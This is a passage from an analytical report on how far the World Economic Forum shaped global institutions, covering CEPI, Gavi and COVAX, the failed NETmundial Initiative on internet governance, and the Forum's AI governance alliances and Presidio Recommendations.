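The Forum was more involved in creating CEPI, though an epidemic had put the problem on governments' agendas first. The Ebola outbreak reported in Guinea in March 2014 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. By 2009 scientists had tested at least seven Ebola vaccines in monkeys, with encouraging results. Only one had reached a safety trial in healthy people before the outbreak, and its developers had then abandoned it. Companies had little reason to fund further trials, because the disease appeared rarely and mostly in countries that could not pay much.

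In March 2015 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, convened experts in Berlin as part of her work as chair of the G7, with Gates presiding. That July, in *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund*, Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar (2015) proposed a fund to help vaccines through the "valley of death" between promising laboratory results and the large trials needed for a licence. Scientists and small companies would compete for grants to manufacture a vaccine for human use, test it for safety and early signs of protection, and build a small stockpile. Drug companies would take on the costly final trials, probably with government help. The fund would start with at least $2 billion, half from governments and half from foundations and industry. Plotkin and his colleagues compared this with the roughly $8 billion that the Ebola emergency had already cost.

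Jeremy Farrar, one of the three, ran the Wellcome Trust, a large British medical research foundation that later co-founded CEPI. The proposal also had support outside his circle. Four expert reviews of the Ebola response concluded that the existing system had failed. *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023) reports a consensus that the idea had long circulated and gained real momentum at a WHO meeting in Oslo in October 2015.

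Three months later, 24 people met at Davos and agreed that something had to be done. Peter Piot, a co-discoverer of the Ebola virus who then ran the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, organised the discussions with the World Economic Forum. The Forum's *CEPI Initiative Aims to Prepare Vaccines to Speed Up Global Response* (2017) says that some of the launch partners "conceived" CEPI at that meeting. But a note that CEPI (2016) published before the launch begins the coalition's history in Berlin, ten months before the Davos meeting. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* describes the meeting better when it says that the participants "consolidated" earlier ideas.

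CEPI's design also resembles the 2015 proposal more than anything known to have come from the Forum. CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016) covers nearly the same stretch of vaccine development, from late laboratory work through the middle stage of human trials, with small stockpiles for emergencies. The plan was less ambitious than the proposal, with a budget of $600 million to $1 billion and two or three diseases to begin with. The tracing test therefore points to Farrar and his co-authors as the source, although the Forum may have helped turn their article into an organisation.

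There is decent evidence that the Forum helped shape CEPI. It was one of CEPI's five founders, with Norway, India, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, and one of its staff sat on the interim board. Within six months of the Davos meeting, expert teams had worked on which diseases to target, how to run trials and how to share costs with companies. An interim chief executive took over in June 2016, and the interim board first met in August.

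Piot gave the clearest account of what Davos contributed in an interview with Cheney (2018), *CEPI, a year in*. He had earlier used the meetings to press drug companies for cheaper HIV medicines, and found this much easier where heads of state and chief executives could talk without lawyers in the room. He said this direct contact made it possible to do things that would otherwise take a long time. Piot helped found CEPI and sat on its board, so he had reason to think well of the process. But he described a gain in speed, which is a more modest and believable claim than that CEPI would not otherwise exist.

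The next Davos meeting also gave the founders a deadline. In October 2016 they still had to secure the first funding commitments, which they planned to do in time for a January launch. At the launch, CEPI (2017) announced $460 million. Japan was to provide $125 million over five years, Norway about $120 million, and the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust $100 million each. Germany promised about $10.6 million for the first year, with more to follow. The approaching launch may well have hurried some donors, but we don't know whether any would have held back without it.

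The main alternative explanation is that a small group of people who already knew one another would have built CEPI wherever they met. Tore Godal, Gavi's first executive secretary, represented Norway's foreign ministry on CEPI's interim board. Børge Brende, Norway's foreign minister at the time, endorsed CEPI in its business plan and became the Forum's president in 2017. Norway also hosted the interim secretariat. With Norway, Gates and the WHO all working on the problem, something would very likely have happened without Davos. The Forum probably sped up CEPI's creation, and it may have helped involve the big vaccine manufacturers, several of which were already Forum partners.

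### Whether Gavi changed health priorities

Gavi changed which vaccines poor countries used. When it started, fewer than 10 percent of low-income countries were using the hepatitis B vaccine. By 2014 all 73 countries then eligible for its support had introduced a five-in-one vaccine against hepatitis B, Hib, diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi's *Annual progress report 2025* (2026) reports a total of 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved.

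Those are Gavi's own totals, and some of the children would have received vaccines anyway. Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi Lived Up to Its Promise?*, tried to isolate Gavi's effect by comparing eligible and ineligible countries before and after its support began. They estimated that Gavi raised coverage with the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine by about 12 percentage points and reduced child mortality. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the ineligible countries were richer and often had high coverage already, so they had less room to improve.

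An earlier study, *Tracking Progress Towards Universal Childhood Immunisation* (Lim and colleagues, 2008), found a smaller gain than governments had reported. Gavi paid countries $20 for each additional child they immunised against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which gave health ministries a reason to overstate their numbers. The study checked official reports from 51 countries against household surveys. The reports implied that 13.9 million additional children had been immunised up to 2006, but the surveys implied 7.4 million. Based on the surveys, Gavi should have paid about $150 million, but it had paid $290 million. *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity* makes the related criticism that tying aid to coverage overlooked how weak most applicants' health information systems were.

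According to *Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines*, Gavi's founders were mainly concerned with the gap between rich and poor countries in access to new vaccines, and paid less attention to gaps within countries. To get new vaccines from the fund, a country had to be reaching at least half its children with the three basic doses against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This rule had a practical reason, since a country that cannot deliver old vaccines will probably waste new ones, but it excluded some of the places where children were least protected. The board discussed a second stream of money for delivery at its Davos meeting. A paper for that meeting estimated that the poorest countries needed another $226 million a year to reach 80 percent coverage with the traditional vaccines.

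The drug industry also had terms for taking part, which a former president of SmithKline Biologicals set out at a meeting of Gavi's partners later in 2000. They included "reasonable prices", respect for intellectual property and a ban on compulsory licensing, in which a government lets another manufacturer make a patented product without the patent owner's consent. Industry held two of the 16 seats on Gavi's board.

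A broader worry is that money for particular diseases displaces other kinds of health care. Jeremy Shiffman, a political scientist, tested this for HIV in *Has Donor Prioritization of HIV/AIDS Displaced Aid for Other Health Issues?* (2008), which compared aid for HIV, population programmes, health systems and other infectious diseases from 1992 to 2005. HIV's share grew rapidly, and Shiffman concluded that it was probably displacing other causes. But total health aid roughly quadrupled over the period, which softened the effect and let some of the other areas grow. This evidence is indirect for vaccines, but it suggests that displacement depends heavily on whether total aid is growing, so the danger should be greater when donors are cutting their budgets.

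Katerini Storeng, an anthropologist, made a different objection in *The GAVI Alliance and the 'Gates Approach' to Health System Strengthening* (2014). Gavi had responded to its critics by funding health systems as well as vaccines. Using interviews and fieldwork, Storeng argued that Gavi had narrowed "health system strengthening" to mean technical projects with measurable results, leaving out the social and political side of health care. If so, Gavi influenced how other organisations framed the problem, which a comparison of budgets would not show.

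Gavi's defenders can answer that vaccines are among the cheapest ways to save a child's life, and that donors may not have given the same money to clinics and salaries. I find the first point convincing and the second plausible. The Forum caused little of this shift, because the Gates Foundation and its partners had chosen vaccines, and which ones to buy first, before they came to Davos.

### COVAX

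COVID-19 tested what Gavi and CEPI could do when rich countries wanted the same vaccines as poorer ones. In 2020 the two partnerships and the WHO set up COVAX, a scheme for sharing vaccines worldwide. Wealthy governments would buy vaccines through a common pool, and 92 poorer countries would get subsidised doses from the same range. A large enough pool would spread the risk of any one vaccine failing and give COVAX bargaining power with manufacturers.

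Too few rich governments bought their doses through COVAX. Most bought directly from the companies, and by March 2021 the United States alone had contracts for more than a billion doses. COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022. Halabi and colleagues report that nearly 85 percent of doses administered went to people in high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

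Critics partly blame COVAX's design. In *COVAX and the Rise of the 'Super Public Private Partnership' for Global Health* (2021), Storeng, de Bengy Puyvallée and Stein argued that COVAX stretched a model built for aid-dependent countries to cover a crisis in which the richest members had their own interests at stake. They also thought its complicated structure gave drug companies a lot of power and made it hard for the public to hold anyone accountable.

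The main argument for COVAX is that the alternative was probably worse. Gavi (2025) reports that COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories, and that lower-income countries received 90 percent of the first billion. Its first shipment reached Ghana in February 2021, less than three months after Britain began vaccinating. That was too slow for people who died waiting, but low-income countries had previously waited a decade or more for many new vaccines.

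Halabi and colleagues also credit CEPI with helping to widen access to the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, COVAX's main product, which they say saved 6 million lives in its first year. Only some of those lives can be credited to COVAX, since many countries bought the vaccine directly. Their study began as an external review of CEPI and relied on interviews with nine of its staff, which may have made it more favourable. They still found that CEPI had less influence over large, established firms, from which it got weaker terms on access than from small companies and universities.

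On both the critical and the favourable view, the main problem was how rich governments behaved. They had willingly supported a partnership that bought vaccines for children in other countries. But when their own voters were waiting for the same doses, most of them would not wait for a share of the pool, despite years of good relations between ministers, foundations and drug companies.

### Gavi's dependence on governments

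The Gates Foundation made Gavi possible, but governments have paid for most of its work. Plotkin and colleagues put donor governments' share of its funds at 80 percent in 2015, and private foundations' share at 17 percent. Another 2 percent came from a facility that sells bonds to investors and repays them with money governments have pledged over the long term.

At a summit in Brussels on 25 June 2025, donors pledged more than $9 billion for Gavi's work from 2026 to 2030, short of the $11.9 billion Gavi had sought. The European Union and the Gates Foundation hosted the event with Gavi. Aidspan, which monitors global health funding, counted 55 donor and recipient countries there.

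Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, accused Gavi that year of neglecting vaccine safety. B.T.'s *USA frigiver økonomiske bidrag til global vaccinealliance* (2026) reported that he stopped the American contribution even though Congress had approved it. KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* called the safety concerns unsubstantiated. On 29 July 2026, the administration said it would release $600 million, which according to Gavi covers the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. That is $300 million a year, about a sixth of the average annual amount pledged in Brussels. Earlier in July, Gavi (2026) had kept its targets of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths by 2030.

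The countries that receive vaccines are paying more themselves. Their contributions reached $200 million in a year for the first time in 2023, and 19 countries have moved off Gavi's support altogether. But for now, a quarter of a century after the launch, a single minister in a large donor country can still leave a large gap in Gavi's budget.

A forum can help assemble an institution that has funders, a well-defined product and governments willing to take part. Gavi had a $750 million donor and a list of vaccines to buy before its founders reached Davos. CEPI had a published design, and the Ebola epidemic had given governments a reason to pay for it. COVAX had money and soon had vaccines, but too few rich governments were willing to get their doses through it.

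## Internet governance: the failure of the NETmundial Initiative

In 2014 the World Economic Forum tried to help build a new body for internet policy, the NETmundial Initiative. Gavi's founders had included the UN agencies that already ran vaccination programmes, but most of the organisations that already ran the internet's technical side refused to join the initiative. It closed less than two years after its launch, with no known effect on what governments discussed or adopted.

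### The naming system after Snowden

The domain name system matches names such as who.int to the numbers that computers use to find one another. In 2014 the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, coordinated this system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, also administered changes to the master list of top-level domains such as .org and .br. Other governments had complained about the arrangement for years. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency monitored internet traffic. The monitoring didn't depend on the naming contract, but the revelations made it much harder to argue that other countries should trust the United States with a special role. That October the heads of ICANN and other technical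 organisations met in Uruguay and issued the *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013), which warned that surveillance had undermined users' trust and called for ICANN's functions to become global more quickly.

### An open meeting and its namesake

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose own communications the agency had reportedly monitored, responded by hosting the NETmundial conference in São Paulo in April 2014. About 1,500 people from governments, international organisations, companies and civil society took part, according to the communications researcher Julia Pohle. They produced non-binding principles and a roadmap for reform. Civil society groups chose their own representatives on the conference's committees. Some of these groups later complained that powerful participants had weakened the text near the end, but much of it had wide support.

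The NETmundial Initiative was a separate project that took the conference's name. Milton Mueller, a professor who writes for the Internet Governance Project, traces it to a panel that Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive, set up in 2013. The Forum and the Annenberg Foundation helped convene the panel, and Toomas Ilves, then president of Estonia, led it with Vint Cerf of Google. The panel's report got little attention compared with the São Paulo conference. Mueller called the new project the "Not-Mundial" because he saw almost no overlap, apart from Chehadé, between the people at São Paulo and those around the Forum.

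There was a reasonable case for the Initiative. ICANN manages domain names and IP addresses, but no comparable body deals with privacy, cybercrime or conflicting national rules. Philip Corwin, a lawyer who followed the project closely, reports in CircleID's *Uncivil Society* that the Initiative was meant to reduce pressure on ICANN to take on these subjects itself.

### From Geneva to Madrid

The World Economic Forum announced the Initiative at an event in Geneva on 28 August 2014. In *New Initiative on Internet Governance* (2014), the Forum said that internet policy increasingly concerned economic and security ministries and companies outside the technology sector, which rarely attended the usual meetings, and that it could contribute its existing contacts with their leaders. It planned a series of regional discussions, followed by a summit on internet governance at Davos the following January.

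The reception in Geneva was cool. Carolina Rossini of Public Knowledge, an American digital rights group, said in an opening speech that much of the process had surprised civil society. She also pointed out that human rights, a central theme in São Paulo, were missing from the day's agenda. Larry Strickling, the head of the NTIA, warned the organisers that the project would fail unless they dealt with civil society's concerns.

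The official launch followed on 6 November, by which time the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) had joined ICANN and the Forum as an organiser. The three partners' launch announcement, *NETmundial Initiative Goes Live, Global Internet Community Invited to Participate* (PR Newswire, 2014), described an online platform where people could propose solutions to internet problems and find collaborators. Governments and organisations could then choose to adopt these solutions.

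A 25-seat Coordination Council would oversee the initiative. Twenty seats would go to nominees from four sectors and five regions. Of the other five, the organisers kept three for themselves and offered one to the technical organisations and one to the advisory group of the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). These five seats were to be permanent, and critics quickly compared the council to the UN Security Council.

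Ten days later the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the development of internet standards, turned down its part in the technical seat. Although the Internet Society (2014) had endorsed the results of the São Paulo conference, its board objected that the Initiative did not seem open, transparent or bottom-up, and said that no single global platform could coordinate every internet issue. It also thought that everyone should concentrate on the more urgent plan to end the US government's role in the naming system.

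The organisers announced on 1 December, after a long discussion at an IGF meeting in Geneva, that they would drop the permanent seats. By then they had 17 applications for the 20 open places and three project proposals, according to The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014). Three days later the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical design of the internet, refused to take part anyway. The IAB (2014) liked the idea of a website for sharing expertise, but thought a highly structured council would discourage broad participation.

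Recruitment did improve. In a letter to ICANN's committee of governments, the NETmundial Initiative (2015) reported 46 nominations by an extended deadline. Each organiser still had a place on the council. Places also stayed open for the IGF and the technical organisations "to fill at any time", but they never took them. The organisers had planned the council's first meeting for January, but it slipped to the end of March.

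The council was a success by the Forum's usual standards, because the Forum and ICANN got important people to join. Its members included Penny Pritzker, the US commerce secretary, and Lu Wei, China's top internet official, and Jack Ma of Alibaba was a co-chair. But the Forum and ICANN hadn't given the council a role that other internet organisations accepted.

When the council met in Madrid on 26 February 2016, it spent its first working session on the withdrawal of the Forum and ICANN. Domain Mondo (2016), a blog on the domain-name business, reproduced messages from the meeting. According to these, Strickling, who was there again, asked, "if nobody wants NMI, then why do we persist?" and added that after two years few people in the internet community saw a need for it. The council's closing statement, published by ITRealms (2016), confirmed that the three organisers' support would end on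 30 June. CGI.br might provide a new home, and there was talk of a conference in 2019.

The Initiative shut down in July 2016. In August it invited other groups to take over its "solutions map", an online guide to internet issues and the organisations working on them. Mueller put ICANN's spending on the project at half a million dollars, including $200,000 on the map.

### Two kinds of objection

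The harshest critics were in the Just Net Coalition, an alliance of campaigners who want governments to have the final say over internet policy. The coalition's *The Caravan Has Set Out for a Neoliberal Capture of Global Governance* argued that the Initiative was meant to replace any future UN body for the internet. It repeated the charge of corporate capture, but with an unusually specific piece of evidence. The Forum's 2010 Global Redesign report had proposed a multistakeholder institution for online privacy, copyright, crime and disputes, in which "the government voice would be one among many". The report also predicted that as more problems moved online, such an institution "would become the default in international cooperation".

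That passage meets the priority test, since the Forum's experts published it four years before the Initiative, and it is good evidence that people in the Forum's network wanted something of this kind. But the 2010 proposal was for an institution that could settle disputes, while the Initiative's secretariat told governments that its council could not intervene even in the projects on its own platform. The organisers may have hoped that the Initiative would grow into something stronger, but it did not develop far enough to show whether they did.

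The coalition also thought the Forum had chosen the internet because the rules for governing it were still new, and so it was easier to take over than an established field. Either the coalition or the Forum seems to have misjudged how established internet governance was. By 2014 the internet had standards bodies, regional address registries, an annual UN forum and many organised campaign groups, and most of them had views on who was entitled to speak for it.

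Many of the other objectors supported multistakeholder governance but thought the Initiative was a bad example of it. A group representing several civil society coalitions offered conditional cooperation in *CSCG Letter to Transitional Council re NETMundial Initiative*, published by its chair, Ian Peter (2014). The group reported fears that economic and political elites were trying to secure a central role, and that the Initiative would draw time and money away from the IGF. It still agreed to help willing members join the council, after winning a larger role in choosing civil society's representatives. One of its conditions was that the Initiative be judged by how much it strengthened the IGF.

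Businesses were not enthusiastic either, although the Forum's corporate network was supposed to be the Initiative's main attraction. ICC BASIS, the International Chamber of Commerce's group on internet policy, said its members opposed the Initiative as it stood. In its letter, which Weise (2014) circulated as *ICC BASIS letter to NMI*, the group complained that a few participants had settled most of the plan in closed conversations. The group also objected that anyone seeking a council seat for a company had to confirm that the company would officially embrace the São Paulo principles, which could raise legal problems for a listed firm. Another practical complaint was that companies can submit only positions their managers have approved, which takes too long for an online platform that relies on quick contributions from the public.

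Steve DelBianco, director of NetChoice, an American lobby group for online businesses, argued in CircleID's *NETmundial Initiative Lacks Backing, and ICANN Should Not Lead* that companies, governments and campaigners outside the leadership were unlikely to accept results they had not helped produce. He wanted ICANN to stick to its technical job.

The Brazilian committee, CGI.br, had the best answer to all this. Most of its 21 board members represent groups outside government. In CGI.br's *Public Declaration on the NETmundial Initiative* (2014), a dozen of its members and officials said they had joined to protect the São Paulo principles, and that the wider community would decide what the Initiative became. They could point to the agreement with civil society over nominations as proof that the organisers listened. This was a fair defence of their intentions, but other groups would still have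 had to join first and settle the rules afterwards. After meeting ICANN in December, the Internet Society's representatives and the heads of the technical bodies said they wanted to settle the rules before joining.

### Whether the critics overrated it

Mueller shared much of the criticism but thought that both sides greatly exaggerated the Initiative's importance. He noted in the Internet Governance Project post that it created no new authority over the internet. Governments kept censoring websites and building cyberweapons whatever the council discussed, and network operators and online platforms kept setting their own rules. The organisers' budget was large for a publicity campaign but very small compared with the cost of running networks. Mueller concluded that people were mostly competing for visibility in a field that had become fashionable. He expected the Initiative to achieve about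 as much as a UN commission on broadband, which had many famous members and, in his view, had changed little.

Two months later he advised civil society to refuse its seats on the council. He argued in a second post for the Internet Governance Project that taking part would lend the structure legitimacy and help the organisers decide who counted as civil society, though he had no objection to working with them on particular proposals. So he thought the Initiative had no power of its own, but could have gained some standing if the groups it invited had treated it as a public institution.

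The Initiative's main products were a website and a map, and no government or UN body is known to have adopted a proposal from either. This is better evidence for Mueller's view than the Initiative's lack of authority. Pohle also described its political impact as marginal. She was writing within about two months of the launch, so this was partly a forecast, but it turned out to be a good one. She did think the Initiative had the useful side effect of making supporters of multistakeholder governance admit how much they disagreed about who should be included.

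### Where the agenda moved

Governments made the main changes in internet governance themselves, or set the terms for others to make them. They began at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In Geneva, governments could not agree on who should govern the internet, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group that included business and civil society. The group proposed the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and several ways to reduce the special role of the United States. In Tunis, governments accepted the IGF but left the American role unchanged.

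The IGF therefore passes the tracing test, while nothing from the NETmundial Initiative does. A mixed group without legal authority proposed the IGF, and governments wrote it into a UN agreement. But governments had asked for the group's advice, so the group never had to persuade anyone that it was entitled to advise them. The governments also adopted only the part of the advice that the United States could accept.

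The summit also agreed on broad areas for policy work and a commitment to involve groups other than governments. An adviser to the latest UN review, writing in APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, calls the summit a turning point in thinking about digital policy. Many governments, especially in poorer countries, say that its framework helped them organise their own policies. The adviser may judge the summit generously because he has worked on it and its reviews for much of his career, but a framework that ministries used is still a more substantial result than the Initiative's.

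The handover of the naming system was a bigger change, but the Initiative can't have started it. The NTIA announced in March 2014, five months before the Geneva event, that it intended to give up its role. It asked ICANN to work out a plan with the technical organisations, and said it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental body in charge. The NTIA's contract with ICANN lapsed on 1 October 2016, a year later than first expected.

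Snowden's disclosures probably brought the decision forward, although the NTIA did not mention them in its announcement. It presented the change as the last step in a policy dating from the late 1990s, when the US government had called its role temporary. Both explanations can be true, since the proposal had been pending for more than fifteen years and the disclosures made further delay damaging. This is close to what Kingdon's model of policy windows would predict.

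The São Paulo conference did better than the Initiative named after it. On 27 November 2014, during the dispute over the Initiative, European Union ministers endorsed the São Paulo principles and called for a stronger IGF (ICANN, 2014). In December 2015, the UN's ten-year review of the summit took note of the conference and extended the IGF's mandate by ten years. A follow-up meeting in 2024, NETmundial+10, drew up guidelines for involving more groups in negotiations between governments. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* lists the meeting among the notable events before the UN's twenty-year review.

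Openness probably explains part of the difference between the São Paulo conference and the Initiative, which shared a name, a set of principles and two organisers. But the conference also had the backing of a head of state and took place less than a year after Snowden's disclosures, when governments badly wanted something to agree on. An open meeting without those advantages might have had as little effect as the Initiative.

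The twenty-year review made the IGF permanent and ended on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly adopted its resolution by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records tension between multistakeholder governance and state sovereignty even at that final meeting. Governments will review the arrangements again in 2035. The long argument over the IGF's future, which had once worried the NETmundial Initiative's supporters, thus ended in a process where only governments could vote.

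### What the Internet Governance Forum has influenced

The IGF makes no decisions, so its record shows what an open forum can do by discussion alone. Most of the evidence points to indirect influence on what people discuss and whom they know. There is much less evidence that a government adopted a different policy because of an IGF meeting.

The most tangible result of the first IGF meeting, in Athens in 2006, was a set of informal groups on subjects such as privacy and free expression. Many countries and regions have since started their own IGFs, and people in the field now tend to see the IGF as a network, not just an annual event. This is a kind of uptake, though only of a way of holding discussions.

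The most interesting evidence of the IGF's influence concerns the domain name system. At its second meeting, in Rio de Janeiro in 2007, the IGF added "critical Internet resources", which include domain names, to its main themes. Governments that had failed in Tunis to agree on American oversight could now discuss it every year without having to negotiate a text. When the NTIA announced the handover in 2014, it cited the "continued success of the Internet Governance Forum" as a sign of growing support for multistakeholder governance. The meetings may have helped convince American officials that the internet community could manage without them. But the NTIA was defending a decision it had already made and would probably have mentioned the IGF even if the meetings had not affected that decision, so the remark is only weak evidence of the IGF's influence.

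Specialists disagree about how well the IGF has worked. Jeremy Malcolm of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in 2014 that the IGF had proved "both unwilling and unable" to do what its mandate required. He thought this left room for something like the NETmundial Initiative. But a joint report by ICANN and the Internet Society in 2025 credited the IGF with supporting the internet's stability over twenty years. Both organisations had campaigned to keep the IGF, and the report came out during the UN review that would decide its future.

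Open participation doesn't guarantee balanced representation. Pohle argues that multistakeholder processes often give too much weight to rich Western countries, because many developing countries have few independent campaign groups or large internet companies to send. Participants at a 2016 planning retreat said the IGF's secretariat was short of resources and warned that its future relevance depended on voluntary donations. Permanent status protects the IGF from abolition but doesn't ensure that ministers attend or act on what they hear. Its next meeting opens in Nairobi on 14 December 2026.

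### How existing bodies withheld legitimacy

The NETmundial Initiative needed legitimacy, meaning that others had to accept its right to do the job it had given itself. It needed this more than a private club would because it claimed to act for the whole internet community, and anyone could check that claim by asking the community's main organisations whether they agreed.

Those organisations had little reason to accept. They already had their own members and ways of working, and the Initiative offered them one shared seat on a 25-seat council whose powers were unclear. If the Initiative became important, it might compete with them for attention. They lost almost nothing by refusing, since the Initiative had no money to distribute on the scale of Gavi's vaccine fund.

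ICANN also needed these groups' goodwill for its most important project, the handover. In its March 2014 announcement, the NTIA had named the Internet Society, the Internet Architecture Board and several similar organisations as parties that ICANN should work with on the handover, and it had required broad community support for the final plan. These groups disliked ICANN's partnership with the Forum, so it would have been foolish for ICANN to press on with the Initiative against their wishes.

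The first refusal made later ones easier. ICC BASIS cited the Internet Society's statement when it declined to endorse the Initiative, and NetChoice cited the Internet Society, ICC BASIS and the Internet Architecture Board. Corwin had predicted in November that no other technical organisation would join unless the organisers rebuilt the whole structure. Each refusal also weakened the Initiative's claim to represent everyone, which gave the next group less reason to join.

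There are other explanations for the failure. A sympathetic account in CircleID (2016) presents the Initiative as partly a fallback in case governments rejected multistakeholder governance. That fallback became unnecessary once the UN renewed the IGF's mandate in December 2015. Chehadé was also leaving ICANN in March 2016, and critics had always regarded the Initiative as his pet project. Both facts help explain why the sponsors left when they did, but not the refusals of November and December 2014, when the IGF's future was still uncertain and Chehadé was fully committed. Cost is also a weak explanation, because half a million dollars over two years was not much for an organisation of ICANN's size.

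Even if the technical organisations had joined, the Initiative might not have succeeded. It would have had better advice and a more believable claim to speak for the internet, but governments would still have had to adopt its ideas. The technical organisations' refusals ended the attempt before it reached that stage. They were possible only because the internet already had organisations with members, a track record and recognition from governments. A forum trying to start an institution in a newer field, where few such organisations exist, will find fewer groups able to turn it down.

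## The World Economic Forum's AI programmes and what governments took from them

When the Forum started building AI programmes in 2017, the field had few established bodies that could refuse to work with it. Large companies, UN agencies and several governments later joined the programmes. The best-documented result is a modest one: Britain adopted advice on how its departments should buy AI systems, which the British government says began in a Forum project. The Forum's broader recommendations, including those on safety, are much harder to connect to anything governments did. The OECD's AI principles came from a similar mix of experts but spread much further, mainly because governments adopted them.

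### From the San Francisco centre to the AI Governance Alliance

The first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution opened in San Francisco in 2017, and centres in Japan and India soon followed, according to the World Economic Forum's *Three New Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Announced* (2025). "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is Klaus Schwab's term for the changes that AI, robotics and other new technologies are bringing. The network now has 23 centres, which the Forum calls independent. Unlike the Davos meeting, they can have Forum staff, civil servants and company employees work on one document for months.

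In 2019 the Forum set up a Global AI Council to guide this work. Its members included Brad Smith of Microsoft and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The Global AI Action Alliance followed in January 2021. VentureBeat reported that more than 100 organisations took part at the start, and the steering committee included the head of IBM, the general secretary of the International Trade Union Confederation, and representatives of the OECD and UNESCO. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the alliance with a $500,000 grant, about what ICANN had spent on the NETmundial Initiative. The alliance was meant to promote existing ethical frameworks and research, because its organisers thought this work was scattered and often overlooked. So any idea a government took from the alliance may well have started elsewhere.

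After ChatGPT made generative AI famous, the Forum held a three-day summit at its San Francisco centre in April 2023. On 15 June it launched the AI Governance Alliance, covering safe systems, applications in industry, and regulation. The launch announcement (World Economic Forum, 2023) included statements from executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM. Nick Clegg of Meta argued in his that powerful technologies should be "developed openly". A month later Meta released Llama 2 for public download. The alliance gave companies a respectable place to promote the framing that suited their products, though a company as large as Meta had many other places to do so.

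The alliance can't have put generative AI on governments' agendas. The G7 leaders had started their own process on it in Hiroshima the month before, and the European Union had been working on its AI Act since 2021.

### The Presidio Recommendations and the 2024 papers

The April summit produced 30 recommendations, named after the Presidio, the former army post in San Francisco where the centre is based. Sixteen concern the development and release of AI models, five concern open research and international cooperation, and nine concern social progress. Many are very general, such as calls to use precise terminology and improve public understanding of AI.

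The World Economic Forum's *Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) asks policymakers and businesses, in its most demanding recommendation (number 13), to create a step-by-step review of AI models before and after release, similar to the checks in clinical trials. An independent auditor or an international agency would oversee the reviews, perhaps with a system of certification or licensing. The report also asks policymakers to consider a global AI governance initiative.

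Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known AI researchers, sat on the summit's steering committee. Bengio has warned that humanity could lose control of AI, while LeCun, then at Meta, has dismissed such fears. The summit worked by consensus, and none of its 30 recommendations mentions loss of control or biological weapons. Still, the summit endorsed the idea of outside review, which is notable because so many participants were company employees. A licensing system could reduce catastrophic risk even if its supporters did not have that risk in mind.

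Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already proposed licensing to a US Senate committee in May, a month before the recommendations came out. A later law that required licences would therefore be weak evidence of the summit's influence, and the recommendations contain few unusual details to trace. The contributors, who included officials from the United States, Singapore, Denmark and Brazil and an analyst from the OECD, could also have taken the ideas back to their institutions. But the officials also brought their governments' ideas to San Francisco, so a later similarity between the recommendations and a national policy could mean that the government had influenced the recommendations.

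In January 2024 the alliance released three papers at Davos, one from each working group. The safety paper proposed a framework for managing risk and sharing responsibility over the life of a model. The regulation paper compared national approaches and called for international standards, and the third advised companies on adopting generative AI. IBM Consulting and Accenture collaborated on the series. In the World Economic Forum's announcement (2024), IBM's vice-chairman calls the company the "knowledge partner", the Forum's term for a firm that contributes expertise to a report. The advice may be sound, but IBM and Accenture both earn money by helping organisations introduce AI, so they have a reason to prefer rules that companies can satisfy with better internal management.

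A participant from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, worked on model release in the safety group and was "heartened by the quality of discourse", according to the institute's *IST joins the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance*. This is some evidence that the group took the subject seriously, but it doesn't show whether anyone in government acted on the discussions.

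### How the AI Governance Alliance became the AI Global Alliance

The Forum renamed the alliance the AI Global Alliance between September 2025 and January 2026, keeping the acronym AIGA. Its September annual report still used the old name, but by January Imperial College London's *New UK Centre for AI-Driven Innovation launched at World Economic Forum* used the new one. The Forum doesn't seem to have explained the change publicly. The timeline in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* uses the new name even for the body launched in June 2023. Around the time of the renaming, the Forum also moved its AI work to a new Centre for AI Excellence.

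The alliance grew from more than 200 member organisations in January 2024 to more than 280 that summer. The timeline page now lists 603 individual members from over 500 organisations, while the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* lists more than 1,200 members from over 600.

Its programme has also changed. The table matches the old workstreams with the current ones, but only approximately, because the Forum hasn't published its own matching.

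| Workstreams in 2023–24 | Workstreams in 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Systems and Technologies | Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities | Technical safeguards |
| Resilient Governance and Regulation | Resilient AI Governance and Regulation | Rules |
| Responsible Applications and Transformation | AI Transformation of Industries; AI-First Enterprises; MINDS, which recognises successful AI projects | Adoption by companies |
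| Inclusive AI (added in 2024) | AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration | Access and national competitiveness |
| None | AI and Energy | Energy demand and efficiency |

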